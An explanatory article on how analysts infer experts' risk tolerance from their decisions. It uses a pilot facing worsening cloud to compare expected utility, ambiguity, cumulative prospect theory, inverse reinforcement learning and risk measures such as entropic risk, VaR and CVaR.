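# Inferring experts' risk tolerance from their choices: prospect theory and risk-sensitive objectives

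## Risk tolerance and what a choice can show

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a person accepts in pursuit of a goal. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to measure it from behaviour. This matters most in dangerous work, where experts (professionals trained and experienced in the task) often know things about the danger that nobody has written down. An expert's decision to go ahead or refuse reflects some of that knowledge, but inferring it requires a model of how the person decides. Prospect theory, from psychology, describes people as judging gains and losses from a reference point and distorting probabilities. Risk-sensitive objectives, largely from finance and engineering, describe people as optimising a criterion that penalises bad outcomes. Researchers can infer different safety limits from the same behaviour depending on which approach they use. Both approaches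 depart from an older theory, expected utility. A single decision is enough to introduce all the quantities involved.

### Continue or stop

A pilot flying a small aircraft home meets worsening cloud and must either continue or turn back. Continuing has a probability p of ending in a disaster of size L. Otherwise, the pilot gets home tonight, which is a benefit of size b. Turning back has a value of zero. The safety threshold, p*, is the highest p at which the pilot still continues.

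The simplest rule for setting p* uses expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Continuing is worth (1 − p)b − pL, turning back is worth nothing, and so a pilot who follows expected value continues as long as (1 − p)b is at least pL. Solving for p gives

p* = b / (b + L).

If the disaster is 99 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 1 in 100. If it is 9,999 times as large, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Only the ratio of L to b matters, so the examples below set b to 1. (Where the benefit arrives even if disaster follows, the formula becomes b/L, which is almost the same number when L is large.)

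The threshold p* therefore depends on the particular benefit and the particular disaster. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a survey in which pilots indicated that they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving and Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village. The pilots' general attitude to danger need not change between those two flights, because a larger benefit b is enough to raise p*.

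A single decision also gives only a bound on p*. If a pilot continues at p = 0.3%, p* is at least 0.3%, and if the pilot turns back at p = 2%, p* is at most 2%. Narrowing that range requires many decisions at different values of p, with b and L held fixed, and real flights rarely provide them.

### Expected utility

Expected value doesn't reflect that the same amount of money can matter more to one person than to another. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli gave the example of a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*). The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli held that a rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 for it but a pauper would not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

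Expected utility theory accounts for this. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers it, and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. Suppose utility is the square root of total wealth. For a pauper who owns nothing except the ticket, the expected utility is half the square root of 20,000, or about 70.7, which is also the utility of having 5,000 ducats. Those 5,000 ducats are the ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent, which is also 5,000 here. A man with the same utility function and 100,000 ducats in the bank has a certainty equivalent of about 9,770 and a risk premium of about 230.

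The square root is a concave function, which flattens as wealth grows, so a loss changes utility more than an equal gain does. Anyone with a concave utility function has a positive risk premium, and economists call that person risk averse. Someone with a linear utility function has a premium of zero and is risk neutral. A convex function, which steepens as wealth grows, gives a negative premium. If utility were the square of wealth, the pauper would want more than 14,000 ducats for a ticket worth 10,000 on average.

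The same shapes move the pilot's threshold. Writing u for utility, the pilot is indifferent when the expected utility of continuing equals the utility of turning back, which gives

p* = [u(b) − u(0)] / [u(b) − u(−L)].

Suppose the pilot starts with 100 units of whatever counts, with b = 1 and L = 99. Linear utility gives the same 1% threshold as the expected-value formula. Square-root utility lowers the threshold to about 0.55%, and squared utility raises it to about 2%. The scale of u has no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change p*. In this theory, a risk attitude (the difference between how a person values an uncertain prospect and its expected value) can come only from the curvature of u. People in experiments repeatedly make choices that no curvature can explain, and prospect theory was developed in response.

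### When nobody knows the probabilities

Decision theorists use the word "risk" only for situations with known probabilities, such as buying a lottery ticket with stated odds. They use "ambiguity" for situations in which the probabilities are unknown, such as facing a bank of cloud.

The standard demonstration comes from Daniel Ellsberg. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) gives a version with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people choose to draw from the first urn when offered $10 for a red ball, and choose it again when offered $10 for a black ball. The first choice implies that they put the chance of red in the second urn below one half, and the second choice implies the same for black. But the two chances must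 add up to one, so no single estimate fits both choices. Assigning a different utility to $10 doesn't explain the choices either, because the prize is the same in every bet.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from choices of this kind, even roughly. He described the people making them as conservative rather than foolish, acting as though the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. His decision rule takes a weighted average of each option's expected utility under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected utility under any estimate the person considers reasonable. The more the person trusts the best estimate, the more weight the first figure gets.

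If the pilot follows this rule, an observer can misjudge p*. Suppose the pilot's best estimate of the probability of disaster is 0.5%, but the pilot thinks it could be as high as 2% and gives the two figures equal weight. The pilot then acts as if p were 1.25% and, with an expected-value threshold of 1%, turns back. An observer who knows only the best estimate sees the pilot refuse a 0.5% risk and infers that the threshold is at most 0.5%, half its real value. The observer has mistaken doubt about the forecast for strong risk aversion.

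### Three unknowns behind one choice

The problem is broader than ambiguity. Suppose accident records put the chance of disaster in certain weather at 1.5%, and an analyst believes L is 99 times b. A pilot flies on in that weather, although under the expected-value formula the pilot should have turned back at a 1% chance of disaster. Several explanations could account for the choice.

The analyst may have the outcomes wrong. If the disaster is only 65 times as bad as the trip is good, expected value gives a threshold of 1.5%. It gives the same threshold if L is right but getting home is worth 50% more than the analyst assumed. The pilot may instead hold a different belief, and think that the chance of disaster is 1% or less. Or the analyst may be right about both the outcomes and the belief, and the pilot has a taste for risk. The squared utility function above gives a threshold of about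 2%. The record of the flight is the same in all three cases, because the choice depends jointly on how the expert values the outcomes, what the expert believes about their probabilities, and the expert's risk attitude.

Hunter distinguishes pilots' risk perception from their risk tolerance. He treats perception as cognitive, the accurate appraisal of the situation and of one's own abilities, and tolerance as closer to a personality trait. The same low cloud is very dangerous for a pilot qualified only for flight in clear conditions and much less so for an experienced pilot with an instrument qualification and a suitable aircraft, so an accurate appraisal depends on the pilot and aircraft as well as the weather. A risky choice may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about the danger rather than a willingness to accept it. In an earlier study that Hunter cites, pilots chose among five explanations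 for why they might fly a risky scenario, and 43% chose the one that signalled a sense of invulnerability. Those pilots may have felt that they were running no risk at all.

On hearing an accurate forecast, the pilot with the mistaken belief would turn back. The other two would both fly on, so their choices would not show how they differ. With only three outcomes, the threshold p* depends on the utility gap between turning back and disaster, divided by the gap between getting home and turning back. A large L with linear utility and a smaller L with concave utility can produce the same ratio, and hence the same p*.

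Analysts get around this by making assumptions about one or more of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, describe two ways to do so. One is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Analysts can then estimate p from data on outcomes and use the choices to infer preferences. The other is to assume the reward is known and infer beliefs. For professional tennis players, it is reasonable to set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers could then work out how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Because there are only two outcomes, players who prefer winning and maximise expected utility will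 choose whatever they believe gives them the best chance of winning, regardless of their risk attitude. For a pilot in cloud, however, nobody can write down how bad a crash would be to that pilot, and assuming rational expectations rules out the misjudgement that Hunter and others suspect.

### Inferring a reward from a course of action

Flying home is a sequence of decisions, and the usual mathematical model for one is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the aircraft is, how much fuel remains, what the cloud is doing), a set of actions in each state (continue, divert, turn back), a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A policy assigns to each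 state an action, or a probability for each action. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Engineers also build systems that copy the actions without inferring a reward, but a recovered reward can predict behaviour in situations absent from the data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

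Two pilots in identical recorded conditions often act differently, which a strictly optimal policy does not explain. According to Rawat and Rust, economists explain this by assuming that each person sees something missing from the data, so a definite decision looks random from outside. As a result, the share of pilots who continue usually falls gradually in the data as the danger rises, rather than dropping sharply at p*.

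Most IRL also fixes the expert's risk attitude in advance. Singh and colleagues point out that existing techniques generally assume people minimise expected cost and are therefore risk neutral. Any caution beyond that has to appear elsewhere in the estimates, most naturally as a larger cost of disaster.

In this field, an "expert" is whoever's behaviour the algorithm learns from, and the label implies no professional training. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this common usage when it attributes the observed behaviour to an "expert policy" that is optimal for some unknown reward. Singh and colleagues also call their human demonstrator "the expert", and their demonstrators were ten people playing a driving game on a simulator. "Demonstrator" is the better word for such a person, since findings about players of a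 driving game may not carry over to airline captains or surgeons.

### Why a safety limit needs a description

A normative or prescriptive decision theory is about how people should choose, and a descriptive one is about how they actually choose. Someone setting a limit for a dangerous task wants a prescription, but if the limit is to draw on what experts such as pilots do, it is hard to set without a psychological account of how they choose.

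Suppose many observed flights show that a pilot's cut-off is 0.55%. An analyst who assumes expected value will conclude that the pilot regards a crash as about 180 times as bad as getting home is good. If the pilot has the square-root utility used earlier, the right figure is 99, and the curvature of the utility explains the rest of the pilot's caution. The mistake matters if the analyst is setting a limit for an operator that has thousands of flights a year and has decided to be risk neutral across them. The limit should be 1%, but the misread L lowers it to 0.55%, so the operator cancels flights that it would want to make by its own standards. If the pilot is risk-seeking, the same mistake makes the limit too lax. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern about robots that work near people in safety-critical settings. A robot with the wrong model of how people treat risk could make false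 assumptions about their behaviour, and the result could be catastrophic.

The pilot's extra caution might be wise, in which case the operator should copy it. Philosophers disagree about whether such caution is rational. Evidence that people violate expected utility does not settle whether they ought to follow it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences. An operator could reasonably decide to keep an expert's risk aversion and correct only the expert's mistaken beliefs, but it would still need to know how much of the 0.55% came from risk aversion and how much from mistaken beliefs.

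## Prospect theory as a model of the decision-maker

In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) collected choices that no curvature of the utility function can explain and proposed a theory of how people make them. The best known of these adapts a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### Choices that no utility function fits

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of these people, 82% chose the certain 2,400. They also offered a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and this time 83% chose the chance of 2,500.

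If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the sure amount means that u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). The popular answer to the other question implies the opposite. The only difference between the two questions is that the other one removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, and under expected utility anything common to both options cancels out. It doesn't cancel out for people, because the 1% chance of nothing matters a lot when the alternative is certain and hardly at all when both options will probably pay nothing.

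The same thing happens when nobody states the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 98 Stanford students bets on a football game against Berkeley. When one option was a sure $10, 64% took it. When both options paid nothing unless Stanford won or drew, 66% preferred the riskier one. The most common pair of answers, given by 46% of the students, violated expected utility. So did 53% of the answers from a group of money managers betting on the Dow Jones index.

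In the 1979 study, the majority preference reversed when gains became losses, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. For gains, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses more on average.

In another pair of problems, people responded to gains and losses rather than to their final wealth. A utility function of total wealth therefore cannot explain their choices, even if it bends one way at some levels of wealth and the other way at others. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine having just received 1,000, and offered them either 500 more or an even chance of another 1,000. They told another group to imagine having received 2,000, and offered them either a loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups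 were choosing between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and having an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Yet 84% of the first group chose the sure option and 69% of the second group gambled.

### The value function

Prospect theory therefore measures outcomes from a reference point, the outcome against which others count as gains or losses. In the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), an outcome x has the value

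v(x) = x^a if x is a gain or zero, and

v(x) = −λ(−x)^a if x is a loss.

An exponent a below 1 flattens the curve in both directions away from the reference point. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. The curve is therefore concave for gains, which favours caution, and convex for losses, which favours gambling. λ measures loss aversion, the factor by which a loss outweighs an equal gain. With the standard estimates of a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, gaining $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 a value of about −129.

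### The weighting function

The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. A weighting function w turns a stated probability p into the weight it carries, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a standard γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5%, a 50% chance gets 42%, and a 99% chance gets 91%. The graph is an inverted S, steep near both ends and shallow in the middle. The psychological idea is that people notice a change in probability most when it is close to impossibility or certainty.

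This accounts for the Allais choices. Lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by nearly 9 percentage points, whereas lowering it from 34% to 33% reduces its weight by about half a point.

Other functions have the same general shape. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec proposed w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η), with η between 0 and 1. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) present both functions as options for an algorithm that optimises CPT value. They also note that suitable weighting functions turn the CPT formula into some risk measures used in finance.

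The choice between the two functions matters little for everyday gambles but a lot for rare disasters. If η is about 0.685, Prelec's function and the Tversky–Kahneman function for losses both give a probability of 10% a weight of 17%. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the Tversky–Kahneman weight is 0.17% and Prelec's is 1.0%, about six times as large. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Most of the probabilities that matter in flying, surgery or diving are well below 5%.

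### From weights to the value of a prospect

The 1979 theory applied w to each probability separately, which can produce implausible values when a prospect has many outcomes. For example, a gamble might offer ten different prizes between $90 and $99, each with a 10% chance. Each chance gets a weight of about 0.19, so the weights add up to almost 1.9, and the gamble's value comes out higher than that of a sure $100, even though the gamble always pays less.

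CPT avoids this by ranking the outcomes and applying w to cumulative probabilities, an approach that the economist John Quiggin and others had developed in the 1980s. Write w⁺ for the weighting function for gains and w⁻ for the one for losses. The decision weights are then

- for a gain: w⁺(probability of this outcome or a better one) − w⁺(probability of a better one);
- for a loss: w⁻(probability of this outcome or a worse one) − w⁻(probability of a worse one).

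The value of the prospect is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. For example, a gamble might offer a 10% chance of winning $100, a 40% chance of winning $50 and a 50% chance of losing $25. The calculation below uses the standard estimates.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 0.10 | w⁺(0.1) = 0.186 | 57.54 | 10.72 |
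| Win $50 | 0.40 | w⁺(0.5) − w⁺(0.1) = 0.234 | 31.27 | 7.33 |
| Lose $25 | 0.50 | w⁻(0.5) = 0.454 | −38.23 | −17.35 |

The total is about 0.7, which is the value of receiving 66 cents. The gamble pays $17.50 on average, but this person would barely accept it for free. Most of the reluctance comes from loss aversion, since with λ = 1 the certainty equivalent would be about $14. The $50 prize has a probability of 0.40 but gets a weight of only 0.234, because it is in the middle of the ranking, where w is shallow. The three weights add up to 0.87. They don't have to add up to 1 when a prospect mixes gains and losses, because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

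### Where the standard numbers come from

The estimates that researchers still use as defaults come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Tversky and Kahneman paid each of them a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions at a computer. Each trial showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside seven sure amounts. The student marked which sure amounts were better than the gamble, then did the same with a second set of seven, spaced more finely. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected. The students judged 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses, with no outcome larger than $400.

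Eight further problems measured loss aversion. In four of them, students stated how large a prize would make up for an even chance of losing a given amount. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150.

Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the formulas to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median weighting parameters were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These medians need not describe any actual student. Someone with all of them would want a possible gain of about $2.74 for each dollar at risk in an even bet, which is more than the median student wanted at any of the four stakes. Tversky and Kahneman considered the general shape of the curves more important than the parameters, which they offered as a compact description of the data.

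### The fourfold pattern

The value function and the weighting function together produce what Tversky and Kahneman considered the theory's most distinctive prediction. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the formulas give a certainty equivalent of x · w(p)^(1/a). The person is risk-seeking for gains when this exceeds the expected value, p · x. For losses, the person is risk-averse when the certainty equivalent is worse than the expected value. Here λ cancels out because every outcome is either a loss or zero.

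| Gamble | Expected value | CPT prediction | Median in the experiment | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | seeking |

At high probabilities, the value function and the probability weighting function have the same effect on risk-taking. For gains, the concave value function and the underweighted chance of winning both make the sure option more attractive, while for losses both functions favor the gamble. At low probabilities, the two functions have opposite effects, and overweighting has the larger effect unless the stakes are extreme. People therefore buy lottery tickets and insurance, and are willing to gamble when a loss is almost certain.

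The pattern held for individual students as well as on average. All 25 were mostly risk averse for likely gains and mostly risk-seeking for likely losses, and 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. But a student who was cautious in one part of the table was not reliably cautious in the others. Students who were more risk averse about gains tended to be slightly more risk-seeking about losses of similar probability, with average correlations of about −0.2. The correlations between likely gains and unlikely losses, and between unlikely gains and likely losses, averaged only 0.05, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. If they are right, an analyst who finds a person cautious about likely gains cannot assume that the same person will be cautious about likely losses, and has slight reason to expect the opposite. Individual answers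 were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between students' valuations of the same gamble in two sessions.

### What fixes the reference point

CPT values outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and moving that point changes the answer. In one of the 1992 problems, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. The median student needed that larger amount to be $112 to find the two gambles equally attractive. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, which removed the losses. The median answer became $149, equivalent to only $79 in the original problem, because loss aversion no longer affected the choice.

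In a laboratory, the natural reference point is the status quo, whatever the person has on arrival. Experimenters can reinforce it by making one option a sure payment of zero. Outside the laboratory, a person may measure outcomes from a goal, such as a sales target or a planned arrival time, and count any worse outcome as a loss.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected. If the person expected a range of outcomes, the actual outcome counts as a gain relative to some of them and a loss relative to others. Kőszegi and Rabin also required expectations to be realistic, meaning that people expect what they will in fact choose to do, so a modeller can derive the reference point instead of picking it by hand. However, more than one set of expectations can be realistic, so the reference point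 isn't always unique. For example, a pilot who sets out expecting to get home may find turning back painful enough to fly on, while an otherwise identical pilot who expects to turn back at the first cloud may do so without feeling any loss.

For the pilot in worsening cloud, the same a, λ and weighting function can describe a cautious decision-maker or a much bolder one, depending on the reference point. If the reference point is the situation after turning back, continuing offers a likely gain of b and a small chance of losing L, and loss aversion makes continuing less attractive. If the reference point is being home tonight, turning back is a sure loss of b, and continuing offers a good chance of losing nothing. All the outcomes are now losses or zero, so λ scales them all equally and no longer affects the choice, while the convex value function favours the gamble.

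The theory's weakness is that it leaves the analyst free to choose the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman separated a framing phase, in which people set up the problem in their minds, from the valuation phase that the formulas cover, and acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed. An analyst who chooses the reference point after seeing the behaviour can make the theory fit choices that would otherwise count against it. To test the theory on a real decision, or to use it to infer how much risk an expert accepts, the analyst needs independent evidence of the reference point, such as what the person planned or said before choosing.

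### How well the findings hold up

The original findings have held up well where experimenters set the reference point and state the probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave the 1979 choice problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though the effects were often weaker than in the original. This is strong evidence about the direction of people's choices, but the problems were hypothetical, as in 1979.

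Real money doesn't seem to remove the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which students in the high-payment condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even those students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. But they were not especially cautious about likely gains, perhaps because they gave selling prices, which tend to be higher than the values people reveal by choosing.

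*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles. The average λ was just under 2, somewhat below the 2.25 from 1992. This average is a better default than the 1992 figure, which was the median of 25 students, but it may not describe an individual expert, and it mostly concerns modest sums of money rather than death or injury.

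### The dispute over complexity

People could show all these patterns because they find gambles hard to value, even if their attitudes to risk are not unusual. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this using gambles with the risk removed. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. In the "mirror" version, the payment was the average of all 100 boxes, in this case $22.50 for certain, so no attitude to risk could justify valuing it at any other amount.

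In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued both lotteries and mirrors. They undervalued the mirror with 90 full boxes and overvalued the one with 10, as they did with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed stronger patterns in lotteries also tended to show stronger patterns in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference is a set of mistakes that people make when they have to combine many pieces into one value. Making the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Among undergraduates with five times the incentives, the patterns in the mirrors were weaker, with the fourfold pattern 82% as strong as in the lotteries and loss aversion 54% as strong.

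Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argue that the result reflects measurement error from a design that confused participants. Wu (2025) circulated their abstract to other researchers in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, and Simonsohn laid out the analysis on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among participants who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its exact worth, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

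Careless answers could produce the fourfold pattern even in people whose preferences don't follow prospect theory. A mirror with ten $25 boxes is worth $2.50, and nearly all the prices on the list are higher, so someone who picks a price at random will probably overvalue it. With 90 full boxes, a random price will probably be too low.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, the mean valuations of mirrors still differ from their true worth in the direction of prospect theory, as do about 75% of the valuation errors. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the task, and that the error rate fell sharply as participants worked through them. Valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remain correlated when he drops everyone who made a mistake.

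Both sides can be right about the numbers, since a typical careful participant valued the mirrors correctly and a sizeable minority made lopsided errors. But careless answering would also produce lopsided errors on such a price list, and people who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too. Neither the means nor the correlation therefore shows that people simplify gambles in a particular way. A plain choice between two options is a better test, because random answers drift towards an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. According to Data Colada, Wu found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. People were more risk-seeking for unlikely gains than for likely ones in the lotteries, but not in the mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated the two almost identically.

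Simonsohn and Oprea do agree that measurement error can look like probability weighting and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to it. This matters to anyone who fits CPT to an expert's decisions in order to set a safety limit. If the fitted γ reflects how the expert wants to treat small risks, an operator has some reason to respect it. If it reflects difficulty working out what the options are worth, the operator should correct it, as it would a mistaken belief about the weather. Economists have no settled way to tell which it is. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of identifying mistaken choices: documenting specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and looking for the same pattern in a related task where it is clearly an error, as Oprea did. The methods identified different choices as mistakes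 and had conflicting implications about which risk preferences are legitimate.

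## Risk-sensitive objectives

Engineers and financial regulators mostly wanted to prescribe behaviour, so that a controller or a bank would guard adequately against rare disasters. They replaced the expected cost with a criterion that also depends on the spread or the tail of the costs. An analyst can model an expert as minimising such a criterion.

Risk-sensitive objectives are built from a risk measure, a function ρ that turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number. Suppose the pilot in worsening cloud measures costs relative to the best outcome, getting home on time. Continuing has a 90% chance of costing 0, a 9% chance of a late diversion that costs 10, and a 1% chance of a crash that costs 100. Turning back costs 3 for certain. The expected cost of continuing is 1.9, so a risk-neutral pilot continues.

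### Variance and exponential utility

The oldest way to add caution is to penalise variance:

ρ(Z) = E[Z] + (β/2) · Var(Z),

where β sets the size of the penalty. The variance of continuing is about 105. With β = 0.01 the risk is 2.43 and the pilot still continues. With β = 0.05 it is 4.53 and the pilot turns back.

Variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose someone with β = 0.05 owes 100 for certain and receives a free offer of a 10% chance that the debt will disappear. The expected cost falls to 90, but the variance rises from 0 to 900, so the risk comes to 112.5 and the person refuses the offer. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, describe an alternative, mean-semideviation, that counts only the excess above the mean:

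ρ(Z) = E[Z] + κ · E[max(0, Z − E[Z])], with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 1, continuing has a risk of 3.61, and the debtor accepts the offer.

Howard and Matheson took a different route in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). Their decision-maker maximises the certainty equivalent of the total reward and has a constant sensitivity to risk, which means an exponential utility function. For costs, this gives the entropic risk measure, which Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, write as

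ρ(Z) = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βZ)].

As β approaches zero, the entropic risk approaches the expected cost, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible cost. For small β, the entropic risk is close to the mean-variance value with the same β. The pilot's entropic risk is 2.63 at β = 0.01, compared with a mean-variance value of 2.43, but at β = 0.05 it is 18.6, compared with 4.53, because the exponential magnifies the crash far more than squaring does.

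Exponential utility is convenient for sequences of decisions. Adding a sure cost to every outcome raises the entropic risk by exactly that amount, so the costs a pilot has already incurred don't affect what the pilot should do next. As Santos and colleagues note, a decision-maker who minimises entropic risk in an ordinary Markov decision process needs to know only the current state and the time. With other utility functions, the best action can also depend on the cost so far. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* handles the general problem by extending the state, which turns it into an ordinary Markov decision process.

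### Value at risk and CVaR

Banks more often look at the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α.

For the pilot, VaR at the 5% level is 10, because the chance of a cost above 10 is only 1%. It would still be 10 if the crash were ten times as bad. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, called VaR the industry standard but criticised it for failing to reflect very large losses beyond the threshold.

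They also showed that VaR can penalise diversification. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. The 5% VaR of each is zero. The chance that at least one occurs is 7.84%, so the 5% VaR of the pair is 100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For the pilot, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% that end in a crash and another 4% that end in a diversion, so CVaR is (1% × 100 + 4% × 10) / 5% = 28. A general formula is

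CVaR(Z) = the minimum over η of η + (1/α) · E[max(0, Z − η)].

In the pilot's case, the formula reaches its minimum of 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28 at η = 10, which is the VaR. CVaR equals the expected cost when α = 100% and approaches the worst-case cost as α shrinks. The two hazards each have a 5% CVaR of 80, and together they have a 5% CVaR of about 103, which is less than the sum of 160.

### The coherence axioms

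Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of costs, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity:** if Z costs no more than Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A decision-maker never treats an option as riskier when it can only turn out cheaper or the same.
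- **Translation invariance:** ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any sure cost a. A pilot who has already lost an hour weighs the remaining dangers exactly as before.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) for any k ≥ 0. Multiplying every cost by ten makes the prospect ten times as risky.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Taking on two risks together is never worse than the two taken separately.

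CVaR and mean-semideviation satisfy all four properties. Mean-variance fails monotonicity, as the debtor's refusal shows, and VaR fails subadditivity. Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity. With β = 0.01, doubling all the pilot's costs more than triples it, from 2.63 to 8.05. It therefore also fails subadditivity, because doubling a cost is the same as adding it to itself.

Coherence may be a reasonable requirement for a regulator but a poor description of people. Föllmer and Weber find positive homogeneity questionable even in finance, because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable. Under this property, someone who would gladly risk $10 for an equal chance of gaining $25 would also have to accept risking $100,000 for an equal chance of gaining $250,000, a loss many people could not afford. Positive homogeneity describes people better when the stakes are modest. In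 Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, the median student wanted a possible gain of about twice the possible loss, whether $50 or $100 was at risk.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people often ignore small probabilities, and this behavior is hard to reconcile with subadditivity. A pilot who disregards any danger below 5% would ignore each of the two hazards above on its own, but would notice the 7.84% chance that at least one will strike. This pilot sees the pair as riskier than the sum of the two individual risks, so VaR is a better model of the pilot than CVaR.

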